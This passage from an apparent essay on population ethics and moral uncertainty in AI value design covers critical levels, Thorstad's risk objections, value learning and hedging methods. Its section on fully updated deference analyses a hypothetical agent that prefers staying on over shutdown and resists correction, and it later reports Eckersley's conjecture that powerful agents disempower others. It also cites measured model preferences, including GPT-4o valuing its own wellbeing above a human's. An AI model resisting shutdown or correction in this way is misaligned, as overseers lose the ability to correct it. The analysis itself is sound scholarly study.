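If the view puts no limit on how bad things can get, it may also favour extinction. Suppose the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Extinction is then better than a gamble between the two if the chance of the worst future is more than about 1 in 10,000.

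| View | What makes a future mostly great |
|---|---|
| No limit on value | Using most of the reachable resources in nearly the best way |
| Limit on the value of the universe | Much the same, if the universe is large enough |
| Limit on humanity's difference, good and bad separate | Having almost no suffering |
| Limit on humanity's difference, good and bad combined | Having a moderate surplus of good over bad |

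The classification shows that adding a limit is not enough to make a view easygoing, but it doesn't show that the easygoing view is false. It is strange for a surplus around one star to transform the value of a million galaxies, but the fanaticism that linear views imply when combined with expected value is also strange. Someone who finds fanaticism harder to accept could reasonably prefer the easygoing view.

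A small target can also be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people build many aeroplanes because they try to. Whether people will try to create the best future, and agree on what that is, depends on what they conclude when they reflect.

### Whether a utopia can be a near-total loss

Suppose the common-sense utopia lasts a billion years and each person lives for a century. It will contain 10^18 happy lives, ten million times as many as have ever been lived. If the best feasible future contains 10^45 equally happy lives, the utopia has 10^−27 of that future's value on the total view.

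A 1 in 10^26 chance of the larger future, with extinction otherwise, is by the definition of the score better than the utopia for certain. Few people would believe this. Moorhouse and MacAskill share the intuition against a much less extreme gamble, with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and treat that intuition as a reason to consider bounded views. Anyone who rejects the gamble even at a 50 per cent chance must give the utopia a score above 0.5, so she can't consistently call the utopia a near-total loss in their sense.

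A defender of the low score can reply, as Huemer did about the Repugnant Conclusion, that people are bad at imagining large numbers. This explains some of the resistance, but a person might still reject the gamble because it would almost certainly end humanity.

The word "loss" can also mislead. Nobody in the utopia is worse off because other galaxies are empty. On a person-affecting view, failing to create more happy people is not a loss. On the total view, the missing lives are a real loss, but the possibility of something much better doesn't reduce the utopia's own value. A low score doesn't mean that life there is empty or barely worth living.

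### Whether a pretty good future is enough

A commenter called William_S suggested in reply to Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future might not be very hard, even if an optimal future is extremely hard or impossible. In the pretty good future he had in mind, the descendants of humans live happy lives but miss some larger opportunities. One such opportunity, which Dai had discussed elsewhere, was to influence universes bigger or richer than our own.

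Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way but didn't think it wise to rely on it. William_S accepted that philosophical mistakes could lose a great deal of value and saw this as a reason to put more work into philosophy. He didn't think it proved that efforts to reach a pretty good future would fail without that work.

Dai then mentioned that AI systems might endanger even the pretty good future by corrupting people's values, deliberately or by accident, for example with arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Dai thought that an AI able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones could help, but building one might require hard philosophy. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful that careful human overseers, working with an AI that accepts correction, could solve these problems as they arose.

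If "enough" means that further improvements have little value, William_S's position depends on something like the easygoing view. But "enough" could also mean that people have no duty to pursue the best future when doing so requires great sacrifice or risk. This second reading is compatible with the total view, since people may be permitted to do less than the best.

Under either interpretation, we can't count on an agent with a fixed utility function to produce a pretty good future. The agent with a critical level of 0 would create 100 people with a welfare of 5 rather than 20 people with a welfare of 20, even if its designers would be satisfied with the 20. If the designers believed the correct critical level was 10, they would consider this a disaster, even though everyone had a life worth living.

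The inhabitants might not object either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could design their own preferences, or their children's, so that they were content with much less than they could have had. Their contentment would therefore be poor evidence that the agent had the right rule.

### When futures cannot be ranked

All these scores assume completeness, which Parfit gave up to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it a very substantive assumption and leave open how much their conclusion depends on it. If a small, excellent civilisation and an enormous, decent one are only imprecisely equal, there may be no single answer to how much of the value the first achieves.

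One way to represent such a view is to use a range of critical levels and rank one population above another only if it is better at every level in the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 10. In the earlier example, 20 people at 20 are better than 4 people at 70 if the level is 0, but worse if it is 10. The view therefore ranks neither above the other, and an agent that chose either would make no definite mistake.

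Many other losses remain definite. Twenty people at 20 are better than 20 people at 15 at every level in the range. Filling half of the available galaxies with people at 20 achieves half as much as filling them all, whichever level is correct. Incompleteness therefore removes some of the supposed errors in population ethics, but not the loss from waste. It would remove more if the range also included views on which additional happy lives have no value.

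The range is itself a value parameter. An agent with a range of 0 to 5 would rank 20 people at 20 above 4 people at 70, because even at a level of 5 it values the first group at 300 and the second at 260. If the correct range extends to 10, the agent is too confident in this ranking.

### Whether the population estimates are inflated

The estimates in the first table could be far too high. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes how its supporters calculate the value of preventing extinction.

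One of his objections concerns how they describe risk. In 2013 Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth 10^8 lives. Even that small reduction would require a large drop in the risk per century. To have just a 10^−8 chance of surviving for ten million centuries, humanity would need to lower its risk to about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the present risk at 15 to 20 per cent per century.

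Thorstad also objects that multiplying capacity by duration ignores the other dangers humanity will face. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, the expected number of further centuries is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. The next table shows how much this lowers the estimates.

| Region | Without extinction risk | 0.1% risk per century | 20% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
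| Earth | 10^14 | 10^13 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^22 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^28 | 4 × 10^25 |

These revised figures are still generous, because they assume each region is full from the start. Thorstad's third objection is that populations may never approach the number a region could support. Global fertility has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

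Slow settlement would matter too. In a model by Tarsney, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and a project to prevent extinction does more good than ordinary health aid if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad changes the model so that each colony grows for 1,000 years before sending people to the next star, which lowers that limit to about 0.15 per cent per century.

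In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that we should give some probability to a future in which the risk of extinction falls to almost zero. A 1 per cent chance of such a future in the Solar System would add 10^25 expected lives, about 250,000 times the figure for a constant risk of 20 per cent. Thorstad recognises that the case for enormous stakes then depends on this hypothesis, which he doubts. But someone can doubt the hypothesis and still give it a 1 per cent chance, which is too large to dismiss as a Pascalian wager.

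Digital people are another possible exception. Thorstad leaves them out of his population estimates, but he accepts that digital minds programmed to value expansion might fill much more of the available space than humans would. An agent built to maximise an unbounded function could behave the same way.

These disputes are about facts that affect how much value a moral error loses. In the discounting example, the agent gave up 333,000 units for 1. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, the expected loss falls to about 107 units, about 3,000 times less, even though the discount rate is just as mistaken.

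A low population forecast doesn't always reduce the share of achievable value that a future loses. If vast populations remain possible but people choose not to have many children, the total view implies that the default future loses almost all achievable value. Thorstad himself notes that increasing the population might then matter far more than preventing extinction. The forecast would support the easygoing view only if larger populations weren't feasible.

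### Errors that matter without valuing size

A flourishing civilisation around one star loses nearly all achievable value only if additional good lives keep adding value. They do on the total view, and also on a critical-level view if the lives are good enough. They do on the average view only when the background population is large enough, as in the comparison of A and Z.

The discounting example requires fewer assumptions. If the agent's choice makes future people worse off without changing who they are, average and person-affecting views can also count the losses, without giving any value to the creation of extra people. The loss is large because the choice harms people across a million years.

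Mistakes about whose welfare counts can be serious even in a much smaller future. Suppose nobody ever leaves the Solar System, 100 billion people have a welfare of 100, and 10 trillion digital workers keep their society running at a welfare of −2 each. An agent that gives the workers no weight values this world at 10^13. With equal weights, the world's value is −10^13 on the total view and about −1 on the average view, so both rank it below an empty world. Creating the workers would also be objectionable on a person-affecting view that counts miserable lives against an outcome.

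## Learning the rule from people or hedging between rules

Designers who can't tell how much weight digital workers deserve could build an agent that learns from people which of several candidate utility functions is right, or one that gives some influence to every rule that might be correct. Either design can avoid mistakes that a fixed function would make, but each relies on assumptions that the agent's evidence can't test.

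### Human choices as evidence

An agent that learns values uses people's behaviour as evidence and applies Bayes' rule to its candidate utility functions as well as to possible states of the world.

Suppose an agent thinks that the correct weight on fish is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. It then watches someone choose fish for dinner. It assumes that people usually act on the correct weight, so it expects this choice 90 per cent of the time if the weight is 0.01 and 20 per cent of the time if it is 0.5. After seeing the choice, it raises its probability for 0.01 to 82 per cent. After three such dinners, the probability is about 99 per cent, and the agent permits the fishing method it would have refused at the start, which harms 1,000 fish by 2 units each and gives people 50 units.

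The agent could instead assume that people eat fish out of habit, whatever fish deserve. It would then expect the same choice 90 per cent of the time under either weight, so it would learn nothing from the dinners about which weight is right. The agent can't tell from the dinners which assumption is correct, and seeing more of them can make it more confident in the wrong weight. On the first assumption, ten dinners raise the odds in favour of the 0.01 weight to 3.4 million to one, even if all the diners would care far more about fish after careful reflection.

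Psychologists could find out how often people eat without thinking or regret it later. But someone must still decide whether the meal or the regret is better evidence of what people value.

If no observation could ever favour one candidate over another, the agent's uncertainty makes no practical difference. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines a fair quantum coin that lands inside a sealed box, which explosives then destroy. One utility function is correct if the coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. An agent that can never find out which will behave as if it had a single function, the average of the two. Under the assumption about habit, an agent that learns only from dinners will likewise always act on a weight of 0.255.

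Yudkowsky also describes an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he didn't, so it has a reason to study political history. Its designers might think the assassination has nothing to do with the value of cake, but the agent couldn't discover that from anything it learned about Oswald.

### Fully updated deference

Some researchers have hoped that an agent unsure of its own utility function would let people switch it off. Suppose an agent believes that one of three functions, U1, U2 or U3, is correct, with each equally likely. It also believes that people know which one is correct. If they reach for the off switch, the agent is probably pursuing the wrong function. The next table gives illustrative values for three policies, each measured by whichever function is correct.

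| Policy | U1 correct | U2 correct | U3 correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue U1 at once | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Shut down and leave people in charge | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, learn which is correct, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The agent would rather stay on and learn from people than shut down, and would rather shut down than guess. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

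The problem is serious if people's real values are described by a fourth function, V, that the designers left out. The agent will settle on whichever of U1, U2 and U3 best fits people's behaviour. The result could be worth 0 according to V, when people would have achieved 60 on their own. The agent will resist correction much as if its designers had given it that function from the start, and it may resist before it has finished learning, because it can foresee where the learning will lead. Making people's behaviour less informative doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent can't learn from it which function is correct, it has little reason to think that people would serve the correct one better than it could.

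Defenders of value learning reply that the problem is the list of candidates. If V is on the list and the agent reasons well, it will refuse to shut down only when staying on is better according to V. In principle, designers could include every function a computer program can calculate, but reasoning with such a list might be infeasible.

This is a fair reply to the example, but it gives up the hope that uncertainty would protect people from a badly chosen list. A longer list also doesn't settle how behaviour relates to value. "People give fish a weight of 0.01 and act on it" and "people give fish a weight of 0.5 but eat them out of habit" predict the same dinners, so watching more dinners doesn't change the relative probabilities that the designers gave the two hypotheses.

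More hopefully, an agent might spend a long time learning all it can while research on human psychology keeps improving our understanding of human error. Designers could also complete the learning and inspect the result before they give the agent any power. Inspectors would probably catch a function that gave children no weight, but they would miss any mistake they shared.

### Whose preferences the agent learns

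Value learning also needs a rule about whose choices count. Eckersley discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats a person's actions as clues to a goal only that person knows. He suggests that such methods may already commit designers to more person-affecting views, because they pool the preferences of existing people.

Suppose 10 billion living people could each give up 1 unit of welfare so that 10 trillion happy people will exist later. An agent that pools people's preferences can count only those of the living, because the later people have none. If the living care little about creating happy people, the agent will decline the trade. Someone who holds a person-affecting view would agree with this choice, while a total utilitarian would object that the agent had ignored nearly everyone with something at stake. The agent could learn the preferences of the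 living perfectly without finding out which view is right.

Eckersley also points out that learning from people doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems in population ethics. Supervisors who judge one pair of populations at a time may well accept every step in the circle of A, A+, B and B+. If the agent's training produces a utility function, that function must contradict at least one of these judgements, and the supervisors may never notice which one.

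### The values of language models

Language models learn from human writing and feedback, and researchers have tried to measure the values they acquire. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world each model preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x) to match the answers. The predicted chance that a model prefers x to y is:

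P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The largest models answered very consistently, with cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

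Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by fitting a curve of the form a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The size of these ratios depends heavily on the method. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b implies a rate of 10 to 1, and halving that difference cuts the rate to 3.2 to 1. The original question also didn't say what would happen to the people in the other option, so a model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of news. In a rerun, spelling out who would die under each option cut GPT-4o's rate from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7.

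Mazeika and colleagues measured time discounting by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved in larger models, and the researchers inferred from this that these models place considerable weight on the future.

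Five years of data are weak evidence of how a model discounts the distant future. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in two years. A hyperbolic curve through that point gives a weight of 0.29 after five years, and an exponential one gives 0.18. After a century, the weights are about 0.02 and 10^−15. The offers were also in money, which people can invest, so the answers, like the market interest rates that Nordhaus used, don't reveal how much weight a model gives to later welfare.

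More recently, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the measured values are stable by asking five models to choose between outcomes, either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of 50 outcomes barely changed, but the exchange rates between them varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The monetary value of a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other settings.

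Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the typical change between two settings, which was a factor of 1.55. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the effect of context. In a related test of how one model ranked countries, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in only 10 per cent.

Even a stable preference may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices in seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promises preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2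 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. The models could do better, since judges preferred the work written after a direct appeal for effort 77 per cent of the time. They did worse when success would fund something harmful. The experiment leaves open whether the utilities affect decisions other than how well to write, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations.

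The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ranks countries by which ones a model would prefer to gain influence, or which ones it trusts more to be a force for good. These rankings are weak evidence of how the models weigh lives, because someone can distrust a government without caring less about its citizens.

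Even a perfect measurement would describe only what a model had learned. People find a rate of 10 American lives to 1 Japanese life alarming because they already believe that nationality shouldn't affect the value of a life. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to correct a model by retraining it to match a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, but the researchers had to decide whom the assembly should represent, and they left out fish and future people.

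### Averaging over moral views

An agent could also hedge, by acting on a mixture of the moral views it finds plausible without waiting for evidence to choose between them. The best-known method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. If P(T_j) is the probability of moral theory T_j, and V_j(A) is the value of option A on that theory, the expected moral value of A is:

EV(A) = Σ_j P(T_j) · V_j(A)

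MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It can prevent some serious mistakes. In the earlier choice between 100 people at a welfare of 5, 20 people at 20 and 4 people at 70, a critical level of 0 favoured the 100 people and a critical level of 10 favoured the 4. An agent that gives each level a probability of one half values the three populations at 0, 300 and 260, so it creates the 20 people, who are a good second best at either level. But it behaves exactly like an agent with a fixed critical level of 5, and that probability of one half is also a value parameter.

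That comparison is easy because both views measure welfare in the same units. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a harder one. A lottery winner can give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. She assigns a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory, which values the gift to charity at 1,000 and the gift to her family at 10. She assigns 0.6 to a theory that gives special importance to relatives, which values them at 40 and 60. The gift to charity has an expected value of 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the gift to her family has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40.

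If she multiplies the second theory's numbers by 50, that theory still ranks every option and gamble as before. But now the family has an expected value of 1,804 and the charity only 1,600. Neither theory fixes the scale between them, and some theories, such as the Ten Commandments, provide no numbers.

Makins proposes that the winner ask how much she would want each option if she supposed that a given theory were true. Her own desires would then supply a common scale. This may help a person who is trying to act rationally, but it helps an AI's designers less, because they would have to choose those desires for it.

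### Why large populations favour some theories

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximizing expected moral value pushes an agent towards the option that is better according to total and critical-level views, even if the agent thinks those views are probably false.

Suppose 10 billion people are alive, each with a welfare of 10. An agent can either raise them all to 11, in which case nobody else will ever live, or leave them at 10 and allow N more people to live at 10. On the average view, the first option is better by 1 unit of average welfare. On the total view, the second is better by 10N − 10^10 units of total welfare. To put the views on one scale, assume that giving everyone alive one more unit is equally good on both. Each unit of average welfare is then worth 10^10 units of total welfare.

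If the total view has a probability of only 1 per cent and the average view has the rest, the agent chooses the second option whenever N is above 10^11. If the total view's probability is 1 in 10,000, N must exceed 10^13, which is still far below the 10^30 future lives that Newberry expects. Making the average view count for 1,000 times as much would raise the threshold at 1 per cent to about 10^14. A large enough population would still exceed that threshold, because the difference in total welfare grows with N while the difference in average welfare stays at 1.

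This resembles fanaticism, since an unlikely theory can decide the matter if it makes the stakes large enough. Eckersley notes a further consequence, that any increasing and unbounded weight on total welfare eventually leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. A defender can answer that hedging is meant to give weight to high stakes, just as people wear seat belts although most journeys are safe. But the chance of an accident can be estimated from crash statistics, and there is no similar record for estimating the chance that the total view is right.

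### Choosing a common scale

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the scale. They assign equal probability to three views. One puts no limit on value, one limits both how good and how bad things can get, and one limits only how good they can get.

| Future | No limit | Both limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
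| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of the common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53. Having it for certain is therefore as good as a gamble with about a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction. This calculation treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views.

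Moorhouse and MacAskill test that assumption with two options. A safety-focused option gives a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. The values below come from applying several scales to these figures and are comparable only within a row.

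| What the views are assumed to agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise judgements | 167 | 1,667 |

The pairwise method gives two views the same value for a future where they seem to agree. The view with no limit and the view with only an upper limit both count suffering without limit, so the method gives the worst future the same value on both. The two views with an upper limit seem to agree about good futures, so the method gives the best future the same value on those two. This makes the values on the unlimited view 10,000 times as large as before, and that view then decides the result.

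Another method gives each view the same variance, so that no view has higher stakes than another across the range of likely futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this method makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

One objection to any scale tied to the best or worst feasible future is that it depends implausibly on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always counts as 1, this discovery would have made any given benefit, such as curing one person, worth less than a billionth as much on the unlimited view. The agent would have stopped giving weight to that view just when its stakes grew. Facts can change a moral view's influence in this way only because someone chose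 a rule that connects the two.

They tentatively conclude that, under both of the methods they consider most plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unlimited view than on the other views.

### A parliament of theories

Some proposals avoid a common scale. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) has the agent imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability.

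| Theory | Probability | Meals it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates count too | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| All animals count | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. That rule also depends on how she counts theories. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but splits that confidence equally among ten versions gives each version 9 per cent, and so would follow a rival theory that she gives 10 per cent. If Kira instead picks the meal most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. But this rule ignores how much worse a mistake might be on some theories than on others.

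Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party then has something to bargain with, because every vote changes the odds. After the bargaining, the agent takes the option with the most votes. In Kira's case, the delegates would probably agree on the curry, which none of them strongly opposes.

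The parliament can find compromises that maximising expected moral value misses. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and options A, B and C score 10, 1 and 6 on the first and 1, 10 and 6 on the second. Without a deal, each theory's delegates face an even chance of 10 or 1, which is worth 5.5, so both sides prefer to vote for C. Maximising expected moral value also selects C on these numbers, but it selects A if we double the first theory's scores. The parliament still chooses C, because each side's delegates consider only their own theory's scores. But if C scored 5 on both theories, delegates who maximise expected value would reject it, so the designers must also decide how cautious the delegates are.

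Majority votes in a parliament can also form a cycle. Suppose three equally likely theories rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the agent makes each choice separately, it can make a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than another available series. Combining all its decisions into a single vote prevents this but makes the bargaining too complicated to work out.

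The probabilities that determine the seats raise the same difficulty as before, and the voting rule adds another. Newberry and Ord accept that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

### Leaving outcomes unranked

Eckersley would drop the requirement that an agent rank every pair of outcomes. In the circle from A through A+, B and B+ back to A, each condition requires one population to be at least as good as another. An agent could satisfy some of these conditions only uncertainly, by leaving the two populations unranked.

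He proves that the agent must do this for at least two of the demands. Suppose it accepted that A+ is at least as good as A, B at least as good as A+, and B+ at least as good as B, and left only A and B+ unranked. By transitivity, these comparisons imply that B+ is at least as good as A, so A and B+ are ranked after all. The same argument applies whichever single comparison the agent leaves out.

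Eckersley's other version gives each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking without cycles must break at least one of the four demands in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. In a circle of 100 demands, that minimum falls to 1 per cent, so an agent could be 99 per cent certain of each demand.

An agent still has to choose when its options are unranked. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, but Eckersley thinks none of these is ideal. Choosing freely among unranked options can also lead to a definite loss. Suppose the agent again uses the range of critical levels from 0 to 10. It may exchange 20 people at welfare 20 for 4 people at 70, and then exchange those for 20 people at 15, because neither option is better in either exchange. The final population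 is worse than the first at every critical level in the range. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it gave up, but then its choices depend on its past as well as on the outcomes.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose goals are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals will disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. The example of updated deference is a reason to doubt the second conjecture, because its agent was uncertain between three functions and still preferred to stay in control. Eckersley's theorem shows that some comparisons must stay open, but it doesn't identify which ones. Evidence about the people in A+ or B can't identify them either, because the conflict remains even when all their welfare levels are known.

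### Trade between people with different values

People with different values could also divide the future between them, without any of them becoming uncertain about their values. If mostly great futures are hard to reach, Forethought thinks the most likely route to one is compromise between people with the right values and people without them, though only under the right conditions.

Trade works best when the two sides want different things. Suppose a patient group and an impatient group each control 100 units of resources now and 100,000 units after the year 2250. The patient group values all units equally, while the impatient group gives each later unit a weight of 0.0001. Without trade, each group achieves half of its maximum, which is what it would achieve if it controlled everything. If the impatient group takes all the present resources and the patient group takes all the later ones,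 they achieve about 91 per cent and 99.9 per cent of their maximums. But if both want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, dividing them equally leaves each with half. If neither group holds the correct moral view, even the successful trade may leave much of what that view values unrealised.

The ability to make deals also makes threats possible. A group that cares nothing about suffering could threaten to create miserable lives unless others hand over their resources. People whose views set no limit on how bad things can get are the most exposed. On the view in the table of futures that limits only how good things can get, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future is worth as much as the difference between extinction and the best future. Someone who holds that view might surrender almost anything to remove the threat, and if she refuses, the other group may carry it out.

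A rule against threats would help, but it needs a baseline to distinguish threats from trades. Paying a group to stop farming animals on its own planets looks like an ordinary trade if the group would have farmed them anyway, but the group is making a threat if it built the farms only to collect the payment. Investigators might discover the group's intentions, but they would still need a moral view to say whether it was entitled to build the farms.
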